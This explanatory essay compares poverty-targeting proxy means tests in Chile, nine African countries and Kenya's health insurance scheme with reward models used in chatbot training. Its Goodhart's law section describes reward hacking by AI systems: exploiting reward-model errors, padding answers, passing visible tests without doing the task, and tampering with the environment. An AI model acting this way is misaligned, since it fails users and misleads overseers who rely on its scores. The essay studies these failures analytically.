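# Choosing measurable proxies for what an AI system should optimise: lessons from poverty targeting

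## Goals, proxies and the gaps between them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a latent goal, which is something a designer wants but cannot observe directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two examples: a college that wants its students to succeed counts graduations, and a hospital that wants to give good care counts readmissions. Governments need proxies when they try to give money to poor households, because in many countries there are no reliable records of what families earn or spend. Developers of AI systems need them because training a model requires a number to optimise, and helpfulness cannot be measured directly.

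Practitioners of poverty targeting have been choosing and checking proxies for more than forty years. The field's best-known tool is the proxy means test (PMT), a formula that estimates a household's living standard from traits a visitor can easily observe, such as roof material and family size. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which takes the figure from a 2018 work by Barrientos.

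### Where the proxy means test came from

An ordinary means test asks people what they earn. Grosh and Baker (1995), in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, explain that this works badly in poor countries because applicants gain by understating their income and officials have few records to check them against. Income also leaves out home-grown food and varies with the seasons. Hospital clerks in Belize, who were supposed to charge fees on a sliding scale, put nearly every patient into one low-income bracket.

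In 1980, Chile's social workers began filling in a form called the Ficha CAS, named after the local social assistance committees. The form covered fourteen variables on location, housing, schooling and work, and each answer carried points. A family got 4 points for cooking with gas or electricity, 2 for coal or paraffin, and 0 for wood. The social worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. Totals ran from 3 to 133, and a total of 50 or less put a household in the poorest 5%.

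Planners chose the weights behind those points to reproduce an older socio-economic index, which statisticians had derived from a nutrition survey. The correlation with that index was 90%, but this is weak evidence that the points measured poverty well if the index itself was inaccurate. An evaluation found that the form overstated poverty in the countryside and could not identify families who had crowded into one dwelling because they were poor. The points were also public, so applicants who bribed a social worker knew which answers to ask for.

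A second version followed in 1987, with a secret formula and computer-calculated scores. By 1999 planners had to recalculate the formula because living conditions had changed and its variables separated the poor from the rest less well, according to Larrañaga's *Focalización De Programas En Chile* (2005). Since 2016 Chile has ranked households by an income and assets test that draws on tax, wage and property records, according to the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022). Although the old form was replaced, Grosh and Baker found that the two programmes that relied on it most delivered 72% and 62% of their benefits to the poorest 30% of Chileans.

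The name "proxy means test" seems to come from Grosh and Baker themselves. They took household surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru that recorded in detail what families consumed, and fitted a regression, a formula that gives each trait the weight that best predicts consumption. (Glewwe and Kanaan had done much the same with data from Côte d'Ivoire in 1989.) In the form now most common, the prediction looks like this:

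predicted log consumption per person = a + b₁ × (iron roof) + b₂ × (family size) + …

The survey supplies the weights a, b₁, b₂ and so on. Officials then apply them to families whose consumption nobody has measured.

### The chain from goal to effect

A transfer programme of this kind has five stages, and each has a counterpart in chatbot training. The household and the chatbot answer below are invented.

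| Stage | A household applies for a cash transfer | A chatbot answers a question |
|---|---|---|
| Latent goal | The family's welfare | Whether the answer helps the person who asked |
| Reference measure | Consumption per person, which surveyors record for a sample of families | Ratings from human reviewers, who compare a sample of answers |
| Proxy score | The consumption that the formula predicts from roof, family size and schooling | The rating that a second model predicts from the text |
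| Decision | Pay the family if its score falls below a cutoff | Adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely |
| Effect | What the money changes, and how families react to the rule | What users get from the adjusted chatbot |

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, so that it does better on some score. The rule that scores the model's behaviour during training is called the reward function. Developers can sometimes write this rule by hand. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move a mug, with a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness. Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers collect human ratings of sample answers and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.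 The predictions then serve as the score.

A reward model plays roughly the same role as the proxy means test (PMT) formula, since both are fitted to approximate a judgement that takes more effort to make. This comparison is an inference from how the two procedures work. It is limited because a transfer office chooses among families that already exist, while training produces answers that no reviewer has seen.

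Rudner and Toner divide the problem into an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and a revealed specification (what the system does in use). The longer chain is more useful for finding faults, because each of its four links can fail separately.

The *measurement gap* arises when the reference measure fails to capture the goal. If the applicant family spends a lot per person, but mostly on medicine for a sick grandmother, a survey would record it as comfortable. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) explicitly accepts consumption as the measure of welfare and leaves its adequacy aside. Most audits of proxy means tests (PMTs) do the same without saying so. Surveys also record consumption with error. *A very poor means test?*, an account by the French research centre CERDI of work by the economist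 Jules Gazeaud, concludes that such errors typically make PMTs look more accurate than they are when the poverty line is a fixed sum of money. The errors matter little when "poor" means a fixed percentage of households at the bottom, because they hardly change how households rank. The same gap arises for a chatbot when a hurried reviewer prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

The next gap is the *prediction gap*, the difference between the score and the reference measure it is meant to predict. The formula includes a family's iron roof but not the job the father lost last month. Any two families with the same traits get the same score, however differently they live, and a standard regression also pulls estimates for the very poorest up towards the average. A reward model can likewise give a high score to an answer that merely resembles the ones reviewers liked.

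A *decision gap* occurs when officials or developers misuse a score that may itself be usable. Grosh and Baker found an extreme case in Jamaica. Their simplest formula, which used only location, predicted average consumption above the eligibility line in every area, so it identified nobody as poor. The same predictions could still have ranked the areas from poorer to richer. A chatbot developer makes a comparable mistake by treating the reward model's score as exact and training the chatbot to keep raising it, well beyond the range that human ratings support.

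Finally, people and conditions change, which opens the *response gap*. Formulas are usually some years old before anyone applies them. For one widely used poverty scorecard, Brown and colleagues found an average of 3.9 years between the survey and the formula's release, and as many as nine in some countries. A crisis can also weaken the link between the measured traits and poverty. With data from Lima in 1990, Grosh and Baker's formula missed 54% of the poor, compared with 43% in urban Jamaica and 39% in urban Bolivia. They suspected that Peru's economic collapse was the cause, because homes still had taps and wiring though the services behind them had broken down, and educated people had become poor. But their sample covered only one city, which leaves less variation for any formula to work with, so the crisis may not fully explain the high figure.

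Families respond to the rule as well. Grosh and Baker simulated this by having a random quarter of Jamaican households exaggerate their size, understate their schooling and hide a radio or a fan. The share of the poor whom the formula missed barely changed, from 41.0% to 40.2%. This result is only weak reassurance, because real applicants do not lie at random, and a family just above the cutoff has the most to gain from lying. In the chatbot's case, the chatbot itself changes, and after enough training it writes answers unlike those the reviewers rated.

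### Counting the mistakes

Auditors of a proxy means test (PMT) usually compare the formula's results with a survey and measure two kinds of error. Exclusion error, which Grosh and Baker call undercoverage, is the share of poor people whom the formula screens out. Inclusion error, which they call leakage, is the share of people selected by the formula who are not poor.

If 20 of 100 households are poor and a formula selects 20 households, 10 of them poor, then inclusion error (the share of selected households that are not poor) is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The formula has also missed 10 of the 20 poor households, so exclusion error (the share of poor households missed) is 50% too. As Brown and colleagues point out, the two rates must be equal when the number of places equals the number of poor households, because each poor household missed leaves a place for one that is not poor.

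If the formula selects only 8 households, 4 of them poor, inclusion error stays at 50% because half the selected households are not poor. Exclusion error rises to 80% because 16 of the 20 poor households get nothing. Most of that 80% comes from the limit of 8 places, not from bad prediction. Even a perfect formula would leave out 12 poor households, an exclusion error of 60%.

Some sources define inclusion error as the share of the *non-poor* whom the programme accepts. By that definition the two formulas have error rates of 12.5% (10 out of 80) and 5% (4 out of 80), so both look far more precise even though each selects the same households as before. Statistical labels add to the confusion, because Brown and colleagues use "Type 1" for accepting a non-poor household, while Grosh and Baker use it for rejecting a poor one.

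The choice of benchmark matters just as much. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an economy of ten people, four of them below the poverty line, whose government can afford to help only the poorest two. Three alternative programmes each pay two poor people, so measured against the poverty line, all three have an exclusion error of 50% and no inclusion error. But the first programme reaches both of the people the government aims to help, the second reaches one, and the third reaches neither.

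The same book illustrates this with Brazil's Bolsa Escola, which paid families with school-age children if their income fell below a set limit. Comparing its 2004 beneficiaries with all households under the poverty line gives an exclusion error of 74% and an inclusion error of 25%. The figures are 51% and 41% if the comparison uses the programme's own income limit and includes only families with children of the right age. Timing can also mislead an auditor, because a family that loses its income a few days before the survey will count as an exclusion error even though no official has misjudged it and it may not yet have applied.

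Whether inclusion or exclusion errors are worse depends on what the planner cares about. Inclusion errors raise spending and exclusion errors reduce it, and Brown and colleagues observe that governments and international lenders concerned about costs have worried more about inclusion errors. A planner who cared only about the worst-off would consider only exclusion errors.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the phrase covers different failures, and they separate four mechanisms.

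The regressional kind can arise from an imperfect measure alone. If a score equals the truth plus random noise, then a rule that picks extreme scores also picks extreme noise. The families with the lowest scores will include some that are less poor than they appear, such as a shopkeeper's family that never replaced its thatched roof, so the group as a whole is better off than its scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nonetheless rates it the easiest of the four to deal with, because a statistician can discount extreme scores by the noise expected in them. The discount corrects the average, but the office still cannot tell which families' scores are too low.

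In the extremal kind, selection picks out cases unlike those in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose a formula is fitted to ordinary families, where each extra member goes with less consumption per head. It might rank a compound of twenty-five relatives as the poorest household on the list, even though several of them earn salaries. This is harder to foresee than noise, since the proxy may work well on every typical case.

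The causal kind arises when the person in charge changes the proxy but the goal does not change with it. A ministry that hands out iron roofs raises the score of every family that gets one, but does not change what they eat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

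Adversarial failures involve another party with its own aims. The Chilean applicants who bribed social workers to falsify the form deliberately broke the link between points and poverty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warns that its results might not hold for models that could.

The harm this does depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for high-scoring options. An office that accepts the 20 lowest scores out of 100 applies little pressure. Training tries vast numbers of answers and moves towards whatever scores best, which makes it likely to find flaws in the score. The distribution of the proxy's errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves for a simple model that when errors are rare but enormous, higher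 scores among the top scorers can go with worse results on the goal.

In machine learning, scoring high on the proxy through behaviour that fails the goal is usually called reward hacking. Rudner and Toner recall a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by looping around a harbour and repeatedly catching fire, without ever finishing the race. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several distinct behaviours. A model may exploit the errors of a reward model, pass the tests it can see without doing the task, or tamper with the environment in which its work runs. It may also, without any trickery, neglect qualities that nobody measures.

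Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true objective has to get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) follows a strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which increasing the proxy must make the true objective worse. *EvalSafetyGap* requires only that the score rise because of a flaw in the measure and not because the intended outcome has improved. A chatbot that raised its score by padding its answers, while remaining exactly as useful as before, would be reward hacking only under the second definition.

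## The proxy means test in nine African countries

Brown and colleagues tested the proxy means test (PMT) on household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys record what each household consumed and what its home looks like, so the economists could compare the formula's predictions with recorded consumption and count the errors. They also calculated how much the resulting payments would reduce poverty, which most audits leave out.

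### From the survey to the payment

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Surveyors record consumption per person and visible traits for a sample of households.
2. An analyst runs a regression of log consumption on those traits. Taking the logarithm makes equal proportions count equally, so the step from one dollar a day to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty.
3. Officials collect the same traits from every household that might qualify and calculate its score.
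4. They compare the score with a cutoff.
5. Households below the cutoff receive a payment, often the same amount for each.

The usual method for the second step is ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Because this criterion makes no reference to poverty, an error of a given size counts the same for a landless labourer's household as for a civil servant's.

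A household score also misses differences between members of the same household. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* that household data may be a poor guide to how individual members live. For example, a widow who eats last in a comfortable home will not show up as poor in the survey or the score.

On average across the nine countries, the traits explained 53% of the variation in log consumption. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017), a critique published by the International Labour Organization, gives a similar figure of around half for most PMTs in developing countries.

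### Why the poorest look better off than they are

Least squares makes a predictable mistake about the poorest households. Write a household's actual log consumption as the prediction plus whatever the prediction missed, known as the residual:

y = p + e

Least squares leaves no correlation between the predictions p and the residuals e. If any remained, a different set of weights would fit better. The covariance of the residual with actual consumption is therefore

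Cov(e, y) = Cov(e, p) + Cov(e, e) = 0 + Var(e)

This is positive unless the formula predicts perfectly, so residuals tend to be negative where consumption is low, meaning that the predictions there are too high. Dividing both sides by the variance of y turns the right-hand side into 1 − R², which gives the size of the error. With an R-squared of 0.53, a household whose log consumption is 1 below the average gets a prediction that is, on a straight-line fit, only 0.53 below it. A family living on 37% of typical consumption therefore appears to live on about 59% of it. The same arithmetic makes the richest households look poorer than they are, a pattern statisticians call regression towards the mean.

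An invented village of ten households shows it on a small scale. The formula knows only the roof, so its best prediction is the average for each kind of roof. (The example uses plain consumption, without logarithms.)

| Roof | Actual consumption of the five households | Predicted consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 for each |
| Iron | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 for each |

The two poorest households consume 1 and 2, and the formula predicts 3 for both. The squared residuals add up to 20. Multiplying each residual by the distance of that household's consumption from the village average of 4, then summing, also gives 20, as the equation requires. If the poverty line is 2.5, the poorest 20% are poor, but no household's predicted consumption is below the line, so the formula classifies no one as poor.

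### A line in money or a share of the list

Brown and colleagues first set the poverty line at the consumption level below which the poorest 20% of people fall, and classed everyone with predicted consumption below that line as poor. In Mali, the formula identified no poor households. Across the nine countries, the 2016 working paper reports an average inclusion error (the share of those selected who were not poor) of 48% and an average exclusion error of 81%. The 2018 journal version reports lower averages of 37% and 72%, according to Yamin (2026) in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*.

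The economists then ignored the predicted amounts and selected the 20% of people with the lowest scores. Both errors came out at about 51%.

Both tests used the same formula and the same families, and only the number of places changed. Out of 100 people, 20 are poor. With an exclusion error of 81%, the fixed line found about 4 of them, and with an inclusion error of 48%, it selected only about 7 people in all. Taking the lowest 20 scores found about 10 poor people. So about 6 of the extra 13 places went to poor people, which is nearly as high a share as among the first 7. These figures are rough because they combine rates that Brown and colleagues averaged over nine countries, but they suggest that the fixed line cut the list off where the ranking was still useful for finding poor people.

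Yamin used the same surveys with a higher poverty line, under which about 40% of people were poor, and found the same shortfall. Least squares predicted that between 18.6% and 32.4% were poor, depending on the country.

Much of the 81% error comes from what the previous section called a decision gap, because officials treated a compressed prediction as an amount of money. Selecting families by rank fixes this without new data, but the government must then pay for 20 places instead of 7. The remaining error of about 51% is a prediction gap, which moving the cutoff cannot fix because half of the families at the bottom of the list do not belong there.

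### Changing what the regression minimises

A loss function measures how bad each possible error is. Least squares uses the square of the error, but a planner who worries about missing poor people might reasonably choose a different loss function.

Quantile regression is one alternative. Where least squares estimates the average consumption of households with given traits, quantile regression estimates the level that a chosen share of them fall below. Set at the 20th percentile, it uses this loss for a prediction q and actual consumption y:

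- 0.8 × (q − y) if the prediction is too high
- 0.2 × (y − q) if the prediction is too low

The loss therefore penalises overstating a family's consumption four times as heavily as understating it by the same amount, which lowers the predictions. In the invented village, any prediction between 1 and 2 minimises the loss for the thatched homes, and any between 3 and 4 minimises it for the iron-roofed ones. With the line at 2.5, the formula now selects all five thatched households, including both poor families and three that are not poor.

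Another remedy is to fit the regression only on poorer households. Predictions then regress towards the average of the poor, so many more households are predicted to fall below the poverty line. But excluding better-off households also removes much of the evidence about which traits set them apart.

Brown and colleagues tried both and concluded that methods focused on poverty generally do better than least squares. In the 2016 version, a quantile regression set at the poverty rate did best in most cases. Some of this gain must come from selecting more people. In the village, quantile regression changed the predicted amounts but not the order, since thatched homes ranked below iron-roofed ones under either loss. A programme with exactly two places would have to pick two thatched households by lot under either formula, and would make the same errors. With dozens of traits, the order can change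 too, because a trait may matter more among the poor than it does on average, so the gain in the study need not come entirely from selecting more people. The fair test is to compare the methods with the same number of places or the same budget.

Brown and colleagues tested the more obvious fix, a longer list of traits, but it did not solve the method's problems. In a larger exercise, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used between 40 and 411 traits per country, with neural networks in place of a simple regression, and found that much shorter lists worked about as well. Yamin, summarising other studies, describes the gains from machine learning in this field as often modest. Past a certain point, additional questions about the house seem mostly to repeat what earlier ones showed.

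### What the payments do to poverty

Error rates are themselves a proxy for the programme's goal, which is to reduce poverty. Brown and colleagues therefore simulated the payments. They gave each country a budget equal to its total poverty gap, the amount needed to bring every poor person up to the poverty line. A government that knew everyone's consumption could end poverty with that money. When the payments were targeted using the PMT, the simulated poverty rate fell from 20% to about 16%.

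Most of the shortfall arises because some of the money goes to people who are not poor, and some goes to poor people who need less than the standard payment. Those far below the poverty line receive the same amount and stay poor. Paying each family the predicted gap between its consumption and the line may not solve this mismatch, because the predictions are least reliable for the poorest, whose consumption the formula overstates.

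A universal payment, which split the same budget equally among everyone, did almost as well as the formula and required no assessments. A simple scorecard based on who lives in the household gave similar results. None of the methods, including the improved regressions, cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter.

The simulation favours the formula in one respect, because it uses traits and consumption from the same survey. When Brown and colleagues allowed for lags of one to two years, the formula did even worse. This strengthens the case for a flat payment, which does not depend on survey data that can go out of date. Kidd and colleagues report that governments often resurvey households only every five years or more, and a family that becomes poor in the meantime cannot join the programme until the next survey.

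The poverty rate is also a strange thing to minimise because it counts people below the poverty line without measuring how far below they are. The cheapest way to lower it is therefore to help those just below the line. Grosh and colleagues explain targeting errors with a ten-person economy that also illustrates this problem. Its four poor people have incomes of $6, $8, $11 and $15, the poverty line is $20, and the government has $30 to spend. Assume that the government knows everyone's income.

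| What the government does with $30 | Incomes of the four poor people afterwards | Still poor | Total shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6, $8, $11, $15 | 4 | $40 |
| Gets as many people as possible to the line | $10, $20, $20, $20 | 1 | $10 |
| Raises the poorest first | $17.50 each | 4 | $10 |
| Pays everyone $3 | $9, $11, $14, $18 | 4 | $28 |

Judged by the poverty rate, raising the poorest first achieves nothing and is no better than a universal payment, but it ranks first on a measure that squares each person's shortfall from the poverty line. The fall from 20% to 16% therefore fairly summarises how many people the PMT would lift over the line, but it does not reflect gains to very poor people who stay below it. The PMT may do somewhat better or worse on a measure that includes those gains, though its overstatement of the poorest families' consumption is a reason to expect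 worse.

### Two readings of the same errors

Kidd and colleagues and the World Bank largely agree on the formula's error rate. Kidd and colleagues put the built-in exclusion error at around 60% when a programme targets the poorest 10%, and around 50% for the poorest 20%. The 50% figure is almost exactly what Brown and colleagues found when they selected by rank.

Kidd and colleagues argue that errors this large make the PMT a way of rationing money that leaves out most of those in need, and that people experience it as a lottery. A local official who helped run a Kenyan programme for orphans described the method as "beyond understanding", and villagers in Nicaragua attributed the choice of beneficiaries to divine intervention or chance. Appeals do not help much, because a family can dispute a wrong entry on the form but not the formula. If poverty were grounds for appeal, more than half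 of the intended beneficiaries could appeal. Kidd and colleagues also argue that neighbours come into conflict when they cannot see why one poor family was chosen over another. They recommend spending more, on pensions, child grants and similar benefits that go to everyone at a given stage of life.

In their 2022 World Bank book, Grosh and colleagues reply that small budgets limit how many poor people a programme can reach. In Ethiopia 34% of people were poor and social assistance covered 8% of the population, so even perfect selection would have missed about three-quarters of the poor. In Madagascar there were more than 20 poor people for each person served. When a programme has so few places, better selection reduces inclusion and exclusion errors at the same time.

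They also point out that a yes-or-no count of errors leaves out how large each mistake is. Rejecting someone at the 19th percentile while accepting someone at the 21st counts as one full error of each kind, although their living standards are almost the same. Confusing someone at the 5th percentile with someone at the 60th counts the same, though it matters far more and happens less often. Error rates of around 50% therefore exaggerate the harm.

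Both points are right, but neither shows that the PMT is worth using. The Bank illustrates the case for targeting with an invented country whose government has $30 million to spend. If the government shared this equally, everyone would get $6, and much of the money would go to people above the poverty line. A universal benefit large enough to end poverty would cost $150 million. But the gain from targeting in this example depends on identifying the poor accurately and at no cost. Brown and colleagues also held the budget fixed, but they used the errors that real formulas make and found that most of the advantage over a universal payment disappeared. The argument about errors near the cutoff does not weaken this result, because they measured poverty after the payments as well as misclassification.

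The critics' case also has a gap, because part of Kidd and colleagues' objection to the formula is an objection to small budgets. Higher coverage reduces exclusion under any method of selection. They would answer that the formula and small budgets go together, since narrow programmes have few defenders and stay small. The error rates cannot show whether this political claim is true.

Both sides have a stake in the debate. Kidd and his co-authors work for Development Pathways, a consultancy that campaigns for universal benefits, and the World Bank promotes the systems that use these formulas. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critical account, more than 50 countries now have social registries (shared databases that several programmes use to select households), most of them built on PMTs. Kenya also uses such a formula to set health insurance premiums.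 Development Pathways does credit the Bank with a more reflective tone in 2022, when the Bank acknowledged that rapid changes in income make targeting difficult.

The main thing missing from the dispute is a common scale for comparing the options. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* observes that little research has compared the benefit of spending on a more accurate formula with that of spending the same money on wider coverage or larger payments.

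### Treating the payment as a decision of its own

Two recent papers examine the fourth and fifth steps of the procedure, where officials use scores to determine payments. Sahoo and colleagues observe that a PMT minimises the squared error of predicted consumption, which has no obvious formal link to minimising poverty. Some of the formula's accuracy may come from distinguishing comfortable households from rich ones, which does not affect any payment.

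Their alternative is to learn the payments directly from the same traits, setting an amount for each kind of household so that the expected poverty gap after the payments is as small as the budget allows. An extra dollar reduces that gap only if the household is still below the poverty line, so the money goes first to the kinds of household most likely to remain poor after any payments already assigned to them. Because this method accounts for uncertainty about how poor each household is, two groups with the same average consumption can receive different amounts if one contains more very poor families.

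Sahoo and colleagues applied this to surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's extremely poor people, including all nine countries in the African study. They estimate that reducing extreme poverty to 1% in each country would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the cost if governments could see everyone's consumption, and 59% of the cost of reaching 1% by using a PMT to select people and paying each of them the full poverty line of $2.15 a day.

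More than half of the 41% saving comes from varying the amounts paid, and the rest from a better choice of recipients and of the standard payment. When the researchers allowed only one size of payment per country, as most PMT programmes do, their method cost $243 billion, compared with roughly $290 billion for the PMT, a figure calculated from the published ratios.

Universal payments would cost about $330 billion if everybody in a country received the same amount, just large enough to bring extreme poverty down to 1%. The PMT would cost only about 12% less, before spending on surveys and officials, which fits what Brown and colleagues found. The learned payments would cost about half as much as the universal ones. The 1% target favours broad payments because the last poor households are the hardest to find. In some of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, even the learned payments save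 little. The estimates also assume that governments measure traits and consumption at the same time, and Sahoo and colleagues expect lower accuracy with older data.

The researchers also trained a version to minimise the poverty rate. It was no better at reducing the rate than the version trained on the poverty gap, and with flexible payments it was slightly worse. Minimising the rate requires estimating how many people are at each exact level of consumption, which is hard to learn from a few thousand households. Minimising the gap requires only quantiles. A loss function based on a measure that is easier to learn can therefore serve a goal better than one based on the goal itself. Training on the gap also avoids the incentive to favour the least poor.

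Yamin changes only the payment rule, not the prediction. The ordinary rule treats each predicted shortfall as exact and pays the household that amount minus a common deduction, which keeps spending within the budget. A household that appears one dollar poorer than another receives one dollar more, even if the formula's estimate for it is based on only a few similar families in the survey. Yamin proves that this rule is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. His criterion is the squared distance between each household's income after the payment and the poverty line, so it penalises paying people too much as well as too little.

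His replacement discounts each estimate according to its reliability, a method called empirical Bayes. A simplified version is

discounted shortfall = average shortfall + w × (estimated shortfall − average shortfall)

where w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one. Suppose that families fall 10% short of the line on average, and that two of them each have an estimated shortfall of 50%. With w = 0.9 the first family's figure becomes 46%, and with w = 0.5 the second's becomes 30%. The government then applies the budget as before. (Yamin's version estimates the whole distribution of incomes from the data, so the discount is not a fixed proportion.)

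This is consistent with the earlier finding that least squares makes the poorest look too well off, even though the discount raises their estimated incomes further. That finding is about the families who really are the poorest, whose predictions are too high on average. The discount corrects for a different error among the families with the lowest *predictions*, some of whose scores are low by accident because the analyst estimated the weights from a small sample. A statistician would correct for the regressional form of Goodhart's law in much the same way.

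Yamin tested the rule on the surveys that Brown and colleagues assembled. In each of 500 rounds per country, he fitted the formula on 500 households and distributed a small budget among the rest. He also tested XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and treated its predictions as exact.

| Average over nine countries | Least squares, taken as exact | XGBoost, taken as exact | Least squares, discounted |
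|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people who receive something | 7.0% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 14.6% | 20.7% | 24.5% |
| Of every 100 units in the budget: | | | |
| closes shortfalls | 70.1 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| overpays poor people | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| goes to people who are not poor | 19.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| remains unspent | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The discounted rule reached nearly 1.8 times as many poor people as the ordinary one, and improved results on Yamin's criterion more than switching to machine learning did. It barely changed how much money went to people who were not poor. The gain came from smaller payments to a wider group, with less overpayment at the top. The government could reduce the poverty gap by as much as under the ordinary rule while spending 6.7% less. That saving is welcome because the change needs no new data, but it is much smaller than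 the gain in reach. The ordinary rule lifted more people over the poverty line because its payments were larger.

The advantage was greatest when Yamin fitted the formula on 250 households, and it shrank as the sample grew to 1,000. National surveys are often larger (the one Sahoo and colleagues used for Togo covered 6,171 households), so a real programme might gain less.

Neither approach worked well in Ethiopia, where the visible traits explained only 12% of the variation in consumption when Yamin tested the formula on new households. All three rules did worse by his criterion than paying nobody, because so much of the money overshot or went to people who were not poor. The discounted rule did the least harm, mainly because it left about a third of the budget unspent. A government in that position needs information that is not in the list of traits, and some have looked for it in neighbours'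 judgements or mobile phone records.

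## Kenya's health insurance premiums: an audit from outside

Since October 2024 Kenya has used a proxy means test (PMT) to set health insurance premiums. The programmes described so far pay households that a formula ranks as poor. In Kenya the formula determines how much a household is charged, so an error costs either the household or the insurance fund money.

The government turned to a formula because it does not know what most people earn. Only 17% of workers have payslips, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that investigated the scheme. Other workers could previously join the national insurance fund for a flat 500 shillings a month, but few did. The Social Health Authority, which replaced that fund, makes membership compulsory and charges 2.75% of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct the contribution from salaried workers'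 pay. Everyone else answers questions about their home and family, and the authority estimates their means from the answers.

### From a roof to a premium

The formula uses 43 variables, such as the sex of the household head and whether the roof is tile or iron. It consists of two linear regressions, one for towns and one for the countryside, so an extra room can count for more in one than in the other. The authority fitted them to a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households, with log consumption per person as the quantity to predict. The last step is a multiplication:

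monthly premium = 0.0275 × the household's predicted monthly means (minimum 300 shillings)

A hypothetical farming couple with two children appears in Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). Their phone adds 2,970 shillings to their estimated monthly income and their radio adds 1,234, while their iron roof takes off 1,710. They actually have 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula predicts 18,500. They should pay about 303 shillings and would get a bill for about 509, of which the phone alone accounts for 82. (The sums are a simplification. Because the formula predicts a logarithm, each trait really changes the estimate by a percentage.)

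Kenya Gazette's *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (2024) define means testing as determining "whether an individual or a household has the ability to pay". Economists designed PMTs to answer yes-or-no questions like this. An office that helps the poorest fifth only needs to put households in roughly the right order around the cutoff. Its decisions stay the same if the formula predicts a bank manager's income for a shopkeeper who is already above the cutoff, or if every prediction is 10% too high. But a premium depends on the predicted amount for every household.

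Another problem is that premiums are charged on income, but the survey recorded consumption. A family that borrows to buy food consumes more than it earns, so it would be overcharged even if its consumption were predicted perfectly.

### Rebuilding the formula

The government published an equation in March 2024 but did not list the traits it used. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said the equation "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian for more than ten months to find out how the formula behaved, and they published their results in May 2026.

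In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the formula, its variables and their weights. The authority did not acknowledge the request, so the reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November the authority sent a ten-page reply in which it named the survey, the type of regression and the variables, but did not disclose the weights.

The reporters could estimate the weights themselves because the survey was available to them from the national statistics bureau. They matched each variable to a survey question, separated urban from rural households, and fitted an ordinary regression to 80% of each group. They then predicted the consumption of the other 20% and compared the results with what surveyors had recorded. Testing on separate households matters because a regression partly fits chance patterns in its own data, so it looks more accurate there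 than it will elsewhere. Academics at the universities of Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

An outsider can do this with a simple regression, given the data and the list of inputs. The method would presumably work poorly on a chatbot, because developers rarely release the training data and a chatbot's behaviour depends on many more choices.

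Even for Kenya, the rebuilt formula may differ from the real one. The authority could have cleaned the data differently, filled in missing answers or adjusted the predictions afterwards. One engineer told the reporters that the government had asked for "a higher yield so that people contribute more". If somebody had responded by raising every prediction by 10%, almost every bill above the minimum would have gone up by 10%, while the ranking of households and the R-squared stayed the same. The rebuilt model would not reveal this change. There is no evidence that anyone made it, but the possibility is a reason to want the actual weights.

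The test also favoured the formula because surveyors recorded each household's traits and consumption at about the same time, whereas real applicants fill in an online form years later and may misreport. The authority says it tries to take answers from government databases instead. A smartphone experiment in Kenya, described later, examined misreporting directly.

### Errors by level of consumption

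The urban regression had an R-squared of 0.66 and the rural one 0.46, which Lighthouse Reports describes as broadly in line with proxy means tests elsewhere. Among the poorest households, the formula overstated consumption for 80% and was right for 16%. Among the wealthiest, it understated consumption for more than 60%. Least squares predictions usually err towards the average in this way, and here the errors change what people owe in premiums.

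The table gives rough estimates of the share of its means that a household would pay on average, ignoring the 300-shilling minimum. The reporters did not publish these percentages, which are calculated from the audit's R-squared values using the same arithmetic as for the nine African countries.

| Household's actual consumption | Share paid in towns | Share paid in the countryside |
|---|---|---|
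| 37% of typical | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Typical | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| 272% of typical | 2.0% | 1.6% |

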